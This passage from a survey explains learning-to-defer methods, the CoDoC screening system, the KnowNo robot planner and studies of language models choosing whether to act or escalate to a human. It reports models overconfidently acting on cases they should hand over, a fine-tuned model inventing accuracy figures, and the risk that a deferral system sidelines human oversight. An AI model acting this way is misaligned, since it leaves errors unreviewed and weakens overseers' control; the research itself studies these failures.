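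Their remedy replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each class and one for whether the expert will be right. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) converts each output g to a value between 0 and 1, and raising one prediction no longer forces the others down. The new loss is also consistent, and it reduced the ECE to 0.030. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer add up to 1.

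Verma and Nalisnick also tested both losses on 10,015 images of skin lesions. The expert was a second model that had access to details such as the patient's age. The distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's error was 8.0 with the new loss and 26.7 with the softmax loss. The new loss did not reduce accuracy on this task or on two others, detecting hate speech and classifying galaxies.

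### When a good division of labour is hard to find

Consistency guarantees assume a model that can represent any function, which real models can't. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied a restricted case in which the classifier and the rejector each divide the inputs with a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect line if one exists. For deferral, they assumed that some pair of lines makes no mistakes (the *realizable* case). They proved that even then, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless two classes of computational problems called NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

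The proof converts a problem known to be hard into a deferral problem. In the original problem, a point is positive only if it lies on the correct side of two hidden lines. The human in the deferral problem always answers "negative", so a system makes no mistakes if it defers on the wrong side of one line and uses the other line to classify the remaining points. An efficient way to find this system would also find the hidden lines.

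The theorem concerns the worst case, and better losses can still help on ordinary data. Mozannar and colleagues propose

−2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} × p_defer).

Suppose the expert is right, and the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to deferral and 0.01 to the right class. Deferring is a good decision, yet the earlier softmax loss is 4.63, nearly all of it due to the low probability on the right class. The new loss is 0.02. If a suitable family of models contains a perfect classifier and rejector, minimising the new loss finds them, although training may get stuck before it reaches the minimum. For small linear problems, Mozannar and colleagues also use mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that directly minimises the number of mistakes on the training data.

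On simulated data where a perfect solution exists, the new loss reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the softmax loss and 91.8% for one-vs-all. The 2018 mixture loss reached 99.2% on the same data, but only 55.0% on CIFAR-10 with a half-competent expert, where the new loss reached 79.5%.

The new loss did less well on real human answers. It was tested on nine tasks, including hate speech, chest X-rays and predictions of reoffending, and on five of them a plain confidence threshold that ignored the expert's strengths was more accurate. Its largest lead on any task was 1.4 points. A threshold is the optimal rule when the expert is equally reliable on every case, so modelling the expert is worthwhile only when the expert's reliability varies in a way that can be predicted from the inputs.

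### CoDoC in breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic system to add a "defer" output, because the manufacturer owns it or regulators require it to stay as approved. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns only when to defer. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), a preprint of their 2023 *Nature Medicine* paper.

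CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1 for the presence of disease, the clinician's opinion, and the truth as established by a biopsy or another test. It does not use the images. From these records it estimates how the scores are distributed for each combination of disease and opinion, then calculates whether the AI or the clinician does better at each score. A weight λ sets the balance between *sensitivity*, the share of sick people correctly flagged, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people correctly cleared. CoDoC defers at the scores where the clinician does better. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that these are typically mid-range scores and that a few hundred training cases are usually enough.

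With so few cases, many cut-offs fit the records equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimated distributions before it compares the AI with the clinician. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC against a direct search for the best cut-offs. The two did almost equally well with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 cases.

The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. An American test used 7,074 examinations, a different AI and a single reader.

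| | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UK: two readers with arbitration | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| UK: AI alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| UK: CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| UK: CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |
| US: one reader | 96.7 | 84.5 |
| US: AI alone | 86.7 | 70.0 |
| US: CoDoC | 96.7 | 90.9 |

In the British test, CoDoC combined with double reading was better than double reading alone and cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and Cemgil report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the rounded rates in the table imply about 20%. In the American test, clinicians read about half as many examinations. The sensitivity figures from the American test are based on only about 30 cancers, so one missed case changes them by more than three percentage points.

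In the tuberculosis test, deferral didn't improve the two most accurate of five commercial AI systems. The test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half of them for training CoDoC and half for testing. The AI systems and a group of radiologists judged who needed a sputum test, and all five systems were better than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved the specificity of the three less accurate systems, by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points, with a radiologist reading roughly one X-ray in three or four.

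Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves, which is normally not allowed. Even this rule gained almost nothing. The radiologists may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but the score didn't usefully predict which ones.

All these results come from historical records and depend on the assumption that the clinician and the AI judge each case independently. The radiologists in those records read images from a normal stream of patients, but with CoDoC they would see mostly cases that are difficult for the AI, and might read them differently. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies with working clinicians.

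### Expert answers and expert time

Learning to defer requires both the right answer and the expert's answer for each training case. The surrogate losses use the expert's answer only to check whether it was right, which makes gaps in the expert data easier to fill. Mozannar and Sontag used human answers for 5,000 photographs to train a model that predicted when a person would err, then applied it to another 50,000 without human answers. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the simulated average annotator and 95.1% for a system of two separate models. It classified 52% of the photographs itself and was right on 99.2% of those.

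A change of staff may require new training data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) objects that these methods are tied to the experts whose answers they learned from. It proposes deferring without such training by using conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. CoDoC's results suggest that the problem is sometimes manageable. On average, CoDoC raised sensitivity by 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9 points for British readers whose opinions were not used to train it.

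Experts also have limited time, which Mozannar and colleagues represent by capping the share of cases the system may defer. The system should then hand over the cases where the expert adds most, which are not always those where the model is least sure. Suppose a fraud analyst has time for one of two alerts. On the first, the model is 90% likely to be right and the analyst 98%. On the second, the figures are 55% and 58%. The analyst should take the first alert, because doing so adds 8 percentage points of accuracy instead of 3. A cap therefore works like a minimum gain in accuracy required for every deferral, set just high enough to keep deferrals within the limit.

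When there are several analysts, the system also has to choose among them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides fraud alerts among a classifier and nine analysts with limited capacity, accounting for the different costs of different mistakes. *FiFAR* (2023) provides a fraud dataset with 50 analysts and compares deferral methods in 300 scenarios. The analysts in both are simulated because having many people review the same cases is expensive. It remains uncertain how well the methods would allocate work among real analysts.

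Fraudsters also change their tactics once a detector starts to catch them. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that no single deferral policy suits such conditions. An earlier thesis of the same title (Pearson, 2024) describes two remedies. One lowers the model's confidence on transactions unlike its training data. The other uses a form of conformal prediction to choose between policies. Learning to defer decides who handles a familiar transaction, while an unfamiliar one goes straight to a human because the estimates for the model and the analyst may be wrong. The system then assigns the alerts without exceeding the analysts' capacity. Both remedies beat existing methods in fraud-detection tests, but the tests in the thesis used simulated analysts, so they don't show how well real people would recognise a new kind of fraud.

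### Experts whose reliability changes

An expert's reliability can change over time even when the cases don't. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite an experiment with 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The optimal rule is the same except that it uses the expert's reliability at time t. The system should defer when P_t(m = y | x), the probability that the expert is right about case x at that time, is at least as high as the model's confidence.

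Mou and colleagues tested two ways of estimating this changing reliability. One gives the network a separate "defer" output for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next and also receives the latest known result of the expert's work. They simulated three experts whose accuracy followed that of real people labelling photographs. With these experts, the recurrent network was 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% accurate, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for a system that ignored time. When they replayed 200 real answers from each person, the gains were similar, but the smallest was too small to distinguish from chance.

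Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, contributing up to 0.58 points when the expert's accuracy suddenly dropped. In a test on chest X-rays, both methods detected 14 kinds of abnormality better than a system that ignored time, but the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the differences easier to see.

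The system learns whether the expert was right only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence when the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check whether the expert's accuracy has changed. They also warn that an employer could use the records of correctness to monitor staff. Another risk they raise is that a system which takes over more cases when it rates the expert poorly reduces human oversight when its own judgement may be wrong. They recommend that experts always be able to override the system.

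## KnowNo, a robot planner that asks when several actions remain plausible

Learning to defer relies on records of an expert's past answers, but a household robot rarely has such records for its owner. KnowNo, a planning method from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, needs only past cases labeled with the right action and a limit on how often the robot may fail. Ren, Dixit and colleagues designed it for robots that take instructions in ordinary language (*Robots That Ask For Help*, 2023). In their main example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

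Earlier planners had no good way to handle such an instruction. Lin and colleagues describe SayCan, which preferred actions that were relevant to the instruction and likely to succeed in the robot's surroundings, but never asked which bowl the person meant.

KnowNo first has a language model write four possible next actions that differ in meaning. The prompt contains the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few examples from other scenes. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five. It then presents them to the model as a multiple-choice question and uses the probability the model assigns to each answer letter as the confidence in that option.

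Next, KnowNo discards every action whose confidence is below a cut-off. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them or stops the robot if none is right. If the right choice is the fifth option, the person says what to do instead.

With multiple choice, the model's confidence in an action doesn't depend on the length of the action's description. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help every time an instruction had a vague number, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of the time with multiple choice. Correcting the sentence scores for length made no difference.

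### Finding the cut-off with 19 past cases

KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set the cut-off. The developer collects cases in which the right action is known and gives each a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.

Suppose there are 19 such cases and the robot may fail 10% of the time. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

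k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18,

where n is the number of cases, ε is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If the three largest scores are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.96, the 18th smallest is 0.85. The robot therefore keeps every action with a score of at most 0.85, or in other words a confidence of at least 0.15.

If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.60, the metal bowl 0.30 and the other three options a combined 0.10, both bowls stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.88, no other option can reach the 0.15 needed to stay in the set, so the robot acts.

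This keeps the right action 90% of the time because of where a new case's score falls when it is ranked with the other 19. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. The robot keeps the right action whenever the new score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20. Ties can only raise that probability. The argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when a developer draws them all independently from the same distribution. The model's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated.

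With fewer than nine cases, k is larger than n and no cut-off can guarantee 90%, so the robot has to keep every action and always ask.

### What the guarantee covers

In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that the set contains the right action. If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the set lacks the right action, so 90% coverage guarantees at least 90% task success.

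This figure is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With sets of 19 cases, the true coverage is below 80% for about one set in 12, and below 70% for about one in 100. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, chosen so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target. For an allowed error rate of 15%, they calibrated as if the limit were about 11%. Labelling the 400 cases took them an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

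The guarantee is also an average over instructions. If 70% of instructions are clear and the robot always gets them right, it can fail on half of the ambiguous ones and still succeed 85% of the time overall. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the failures are harmless, so a developer worried about dangerous mistakes, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave, would need a separate calibration set for dangerous instructions.

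The failures can also be concentrated in the actions the robot takes alone. A robot that asks in two thirds of cases and fails in 15% of all cases could be wrong in 45% of the actions it takes without asking. Selective prediction can limit the error rate on the cases a system handles itself, but KnowNo limits only the error rate across all cases.

Some of KnowNo's successes are due to luck. In one kitchen scene with two drawers and two kinds of soda, the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer. KnowNo kept only one action, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. The trial counts as a success, although the robot should have asked. Ren and colleagues attribute KnowNo's choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

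Ren and colleagues also show that KnowNo keeps the average set as small as possible if the model's confidences equal the true probabilities. But smaller sets don't always mean fewer questions. For example, over three tasks, sets of one, two and two actions are smaller on average than sets of one, one and four, but they lead to two questions instead of one. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) therefore limits both how often the robot asks and how often the set misses the right action. Its method tests many settings on calibration data and accepts only those that satisfy both limits, though sometimes no setting does.

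### Tasks with several steps

A separate guarantee for each step isn't enough for a longer task. If the robot kept the right action 90% of the time at each of five steps, and the misses were independent, it would keep it at all five only 59% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one case and scores it by its weakest step. If the model gives the right actions confidences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the sequence scores 0.3. The developer calibrates on these lowest values and applies the resulting cut-off at every step. If the lowest confidence in a new sequence is above the cut-off, so are all the others, and the robot keeps the right action among its options throughout. The robot can check each step without knowing the later ones.

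In the calibration sequences, every earlier action is correct. A robot that makes a mistake may end up in a situation unlike any in those sequences, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee. With a reliable helper, the robot can make its first mistake only if the set lacks the right action, and that sequence already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

The drawback is that a single hard step determines the score of a whole sequence. This lowers the cut-off, so the robot keeps more actions and asks more often, even at easy steps.

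In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) measured this drawback for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Their method also uses the worst step of each route, but it allows routes of different lengths and relaxes the cut-off at steps where the agent has no clear favourite. They compared it with a simpler method that calibrates on steps pooled from all routes. With a 90% target, pooling kept the right move in the set at 85.4% of the steps taken by one navigation model, DUET. Their method kept it at 96.5%, but the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7.

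When Feliren and colleagues randomly split one pool of routes into calibration and test sets, the share of routes on which the method kept every right move was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. That share fell below the target in all but one of the conditions they compared when they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, because the calibration and test routes were no longer exchangeable. Some conformal methods can correct for such changes in the data.

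They also simulated a helper who was never wrong. Without help, DUET reached its goal on 71.2% of routes. When it asked whenever more than one move remained, it succeeded on 98.8% of routes and asked at 68.7% of steps. When it asked only if more than eight moves remained, it succeeded on 91.1% and asked at 32.3% of steps. The higher threshold cuts the questions by more than half but loses the guarantee, because the agent now picks the move it ranks highest from as many as eight.

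### The 2023 experiments

Ren and colleagues ran most of their tests with PaLM 2, a Google language model that newer models have since surpassed. Because the results reflect the planners of 2023, they don't show how often a robot would need help today.

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions contained unusual names ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague numbers ("a few blocks") or vague positions ("next to the green bowl"). The target success rate was 85%, and each method had 200 trials for each type of instruction. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. One alternative was to ask the model whether it was certain, which gave the user no way to choose a success rate. KnowNo asked for help in 18% of cases with unusual names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

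The main comparison was with Simple Set, which uses the same confidences but adds actions to a set, from most to least likely, until their total confidence passes a chosen threshold. Since this total isn't calibrated, Ren and colleagues adjusted the threshold in simulation until Simple Set made as many planning errors as KnowNo. They then ran both methods on real robots and counted the robots' questions.

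| | KnowNo | Simple Set | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: right plan (%) | 76 | 76 | 41 |
| Sorting: task success (%) | 74 | 72 | 38 |
| Sorting: steps with help (%) | 58 | 72 | 0 |
| Sorting: trials with help (%) | 92 | 100 | 0 |
| Kitchen: right plan (%) | 87 | 87 | 62 |
| Kitchen: task success (%) | 76 | 75 | 51 |
| Kitchen: cases with help (%) | 67 | 81 | 0 |

In the sorting task, an arm placed three toy foods on two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which were in the prompt. The target was 75%, and each method had 50 trials. KnowNo asked at fewer steps than Simple Set, but it still needed help at least once in 92% of the trials. A person would have had to stay nearby for almost every job, so KnowNo reduced the number of interruptions but barely increased the number of jobs the robot could do alone.

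The kitchen robot fetched drinks and snacks, and put things in drawers or threw them away. The guarantee covered only its choice of action, and its plans were right 87% of the time, above the 85% target. It completed only 76% of the tasks because its movements worked only about 86% of the time.

Ren and colleagues also avoided some perception errors in the experiments by not putting toys of similar colour on the table together. The object detector often confused such toys, for example peanut butter and a meat patty.

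### Why a weak model still meets the target

Ren and colleagues also replaced PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the kitchen scenarios, though they didn't run this version on the robot. The plans were still right 87% of the time. GPT-3.5 was worse at the multiple-choice questions and favoured the letters D and E over A and B. As a result, it often gave the right actions low confidence in the calibration cases, which lowered the cut-off. The average set grew from 2.22 actions to 2.50, and the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%.

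In the extreme case, a model gives all five options a confidence of 0.2 every time. All the calibration scores are then 0.8, so the robot keeps every option and always asks for help. If the person answers reliably, the robot never fails. It can therefore meet the target success rate even when the model's confidence doesn't separate right actions from wrong ones at all. The rate of asking shows how well the confidence separates them.

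A better planner mainly reduces how often the robot asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller conformal sets, and robots using it asked less often than robots using other planners. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain which actions fit the instruction before the conformal step, so that its uncertainty better matches how ambiguous the instruction is.

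### Errors of perception and movement

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the scene description is correct, the robot can carry out the chosen action, and the person answers correctly. Much of the later work tries to remove one of these conditions.

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, drop the assumption that the robot has recognised every object. They measure uncertainty about what the camera shows separately from uncertainty about the plan. Conformal prediction normally starts with a chosen error rate and finds a set of labels. For objects, they reverse this by finding the error rate that would leave only one label in the set, and use that rate as the uncertainty score. If the score is too high, the robot looks again instead of asking a person. Together with extra training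 on cases where the model was confident, this reduced the variability of the model's outputs by up to 40% and raised task success by up to 5%. The score is useful for deciding when to look again, but it isn't a guarantee for the particular image, because conformal guarantees apply to error rates chosen in advance.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers robots that must keep a safe distance from certain kinds of object. The robot builds a map as it moves and uses conformal prediction to allow for errors in the map. The user sets the target mission success rate, and the method works without knowledge of what errors the sensors tend to make.

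*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in movement, such as the kitchen robot's clumsiness. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there is no list of actions to choose from. Liu and colleagues train a predictor of how far the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's, and the robot asks when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. They then test each candidate threshold on complete tasks, so a dropped bowl counts as a failure even if the plan was right.

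A threshold passes if a robot that failed at exactly the allowed rate would be very unlikely to fail so few times. Suppose the developer allows a 20% failure rate, tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, and accepts a 10% risk of approving any threshold whose true failure rate is above 20%. Each threshold is then tested at the 1% level and passes if it has at most 10 failures. The developer picks the passing threshold that led to the fewest questions.

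On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, this method reached its targets, which ranged from 35% to 80%, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type, and missed the other by 1.1 percentage points. The robots asked at 14% to 66% of decision points. For one model, asking equally often but at random points gave an average success rate 6.5 points lower, so the predictor helped choose when to ask. But on long tasks, the same model asked at 66% of decision points and still succeeded only 43% of the time. The method also needs new calibration runs whenever the robot adds an expert's corrections to its memory.

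### Open-ended answers

KnowNo can choose only among five options, and it needs access to the model's token probabilities. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its system translates an instruction into a logical formula that a robot planner can use, such as one requiring the robot to pick up the red box and then put it in storage. The language model writes the formula piece by piece without a fixed list of options, and the system estimates confidence in each piece from how well multiple samples agree.

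If conformal prediction leaves more than one answer, the system consults a second language model before asking the user. It keeps only the answers in both models' sets, and if several remain, the user chooses among them. In one test, this reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes a similar approach with teams of robots, which consult one another before asking a person. Both methods still depend on the person answering correctly.

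### Helpers who make mistakes

When the helper can make mistakes, the coverage of the sets no longer equals the success rate. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) studies people who choose from conformal sets and proves that their accuracy is at least the coverage times their chance of choosing correctly when the set contains the right answer. If both are 90%, the guaranteed accuracy is 81%. KnowNo loses less because it consults the person only in some cases. If the kitchen robot asks in 67% of cases and the person chooses wrongly in one in ten of those, its guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 78%.

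Seeing a conformal set may help people choose well. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found in a randomised trial that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that estimates whether a person's help will be useful. The robot explores tunnels, and an operator can send it a new waypoint when it gets stuck. From 134 recorded missions in simulation, the system learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. It also learned when to alert the operator, through training that rewarded alerts that led to newly explored ground and penalised those that did not. In tests, including a study with a physical robot, the system improved exploration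 and reduced unnecessary alerts. It helped novices without making experts perform worse. Unlike KnowNo, it does not guarantee a success rate.

The helper can also be another AI system. Sun, Li and Tian (2026), in *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, paired π0.5, a fast model for controlling robots, with OpenAI's much slower GPT-6 Astra. A small detector, trained on how often π0.5 failed when it continued from a given situation, triggers the handover. π0.5 succeeded in 191 of 200 simulated episodes alone and in 195 with Astra available, a difference that could be chance. The detector called Astra in 61 episodes, and in 48 of them Astra returned control without moving the arm. π0.5 succeeded 78% of the time when it continued alone from the points where the detector had first called Astra, so most of the calls were unnecessary. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026)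 keeps the conformal sets and also lets the robot learn a skill it lacks.

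## Eight language models deciding whether to act or escalate

In KnowNo, the language model supplies probabilities, and a cut-off set in advance determines whether the system asks for help. An agent without such a cut-off makes this choice itself, if only implicitly, every time it runs a command or sends a reply. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight language models this choice and compared their decisions with the cost rule derived earlier, under which an agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − c_l/c_w.

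### A prediction, then a decision

The main tasks came from four large datasets of human decisions, each with two possible answers. The model had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer rated higher. The actual human decision counted as the right answer.

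Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case, gave its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human.

Most prompts also contained a hint from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by their features. A hint might report that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. This gave the model an accuracy figure from outside, so the researchers could vary the figure and watch how the model's decisions changed, whatever the model's confidence in itself. (The figure describes the tree's rule, so it matches the model's own chance of being right only if the model follows that rule.)

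### Implicit thresholds and self-estimates

All eight models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, though the decline was uneven for several. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. They call this accuracy the model's *implicit threshold*.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
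| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 91% | GPT-5-mini: 53% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B: 56% | Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B: above 100% | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the accuracy given in the hint were 100%. The larger model has the higher threshold in two families and the lower one in the other two, so neither size nor family predicts the threshold.

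The prompts behind these figures did not specify how bad a mistake was compared with a question, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But each suits a particular ratio between the two. GPT-5-mini acts as if a mistake were about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. A company that replaced one model with the other would change how much work reached its staff, even if it kept the same instructions.

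To estimate a model's confidence in itself, the researchers removed the hint. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and also escalates 30% when a hint states an accuracy of 85%, its self-estimated accuracy is 85%. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's confidence, not its general caution.

The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, while their self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral was also very reluctant to act, despite its high confidence. In general, the models' self-estimates did not predict their thresholds for acting, so a developer has to measure both.

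GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. These errors cancel out in the average, but the user still gets both needless questions about loans and unreviewed mistakes about comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss. Take the earlier threshold of 75%, where a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question. A model that overestimates its chances by 15 points will act whenever its real chance is above 60%. At 60%, acting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for asking.

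### Stating the costs

The researchers then tried to move two models to that 75% threshold. They told the models that implementing a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, let them reason more before replying, or did both. They counted escalating as correct when the accuracy for that kind of case was below 75%, and acting as correct when it was above.

| Correct decisions (%) | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
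|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Hint and costs | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially only with both changes. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted in cases it should have handed over. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest setting still leaves some reasoning on. Even with the accuracy figure and the cost ratio in the prompt, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly between acting and escalating about one time in eight.

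### Fine-tuning on the cost rule

Additional training nearly eliminated the remaining errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to subtract the accuracy given in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. At a stated accuracy of 91%, the product is 0.9 if the cost ratio is 10, so the model should act, and 1.8 if the ratio is 20, so it should escalate. The trained model decided correctly 98.3% to 100% of the time on every dataset and every wording of the costs, including on the film task, which was left out of training.

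Without the hint, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still did the calculation correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates what the model knew about its own reliability. The test averaged six cost ratios, whose thresholds are:

| Cost ratio | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (%) | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 90 | 95 | 98 |

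Any estimate between 75% and 85% leads the model to act at a ratio of 2 and to escalate at 8 or more. Those decisions are often right, but a program that wrote "80%" for every case would make the same ones. The exact estimate matters much only at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is close to the real accuracies. At that ratio, 48% to 68% of the trained model's decisions were correct, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The training taught the model to turn a probability into a decision but not to estimate the probability, and an agent at work rarely has a decision tree that provides one.

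Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried the harder version, in which the prompt contains no figure. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 to answer trivia questions only when its own corrected P(True) score was above the stated threshold. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not seen. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 it scored no better than a model that never answers, which would score zero. Asking it to reply in a few words made it answer 93% of the time. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at a threshold it had not seen, though Moon trained that model only once.

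### The nearest tests on other models

Nobody appears to have repeated *Act or Escalate?* on the strongest models of late 2026. In several related experiments, models must answer or abstain under stated penalties, and one of these experiments includes three of the same eight models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose.

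GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick were among them, although both had implicit thresholds above 90% in the escalation test. The two tests use different tasks, and only one lets the model hand the decision to a human, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A threshold measured with one prompt may not hold with another, so a developer would need to measure it in the setting where the agent will work.

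Wang and colleagues also had a program make each decision by applying the cost rule to the model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. The program improved the decisions for all ten models but did not correct their overconfidence. All ten still scored below zero, so a model that never answered these questions would have beaten them all.

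The form of the instruction can matter more than the numbers in it. When Moon tested 12 versions of small open models at a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Giving the models the probability of being right made little difference. They scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers still hardly changed with the threshold.

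*I-CALM* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-5 mini on trivia questions. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 barely changed the share of the model's answers that were wrong, which went from 0.418 to 0.425. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 cut that share to 0.285. But a right answer earned only 1 point, so when abstaining earned 40, the model should have abstained every time.

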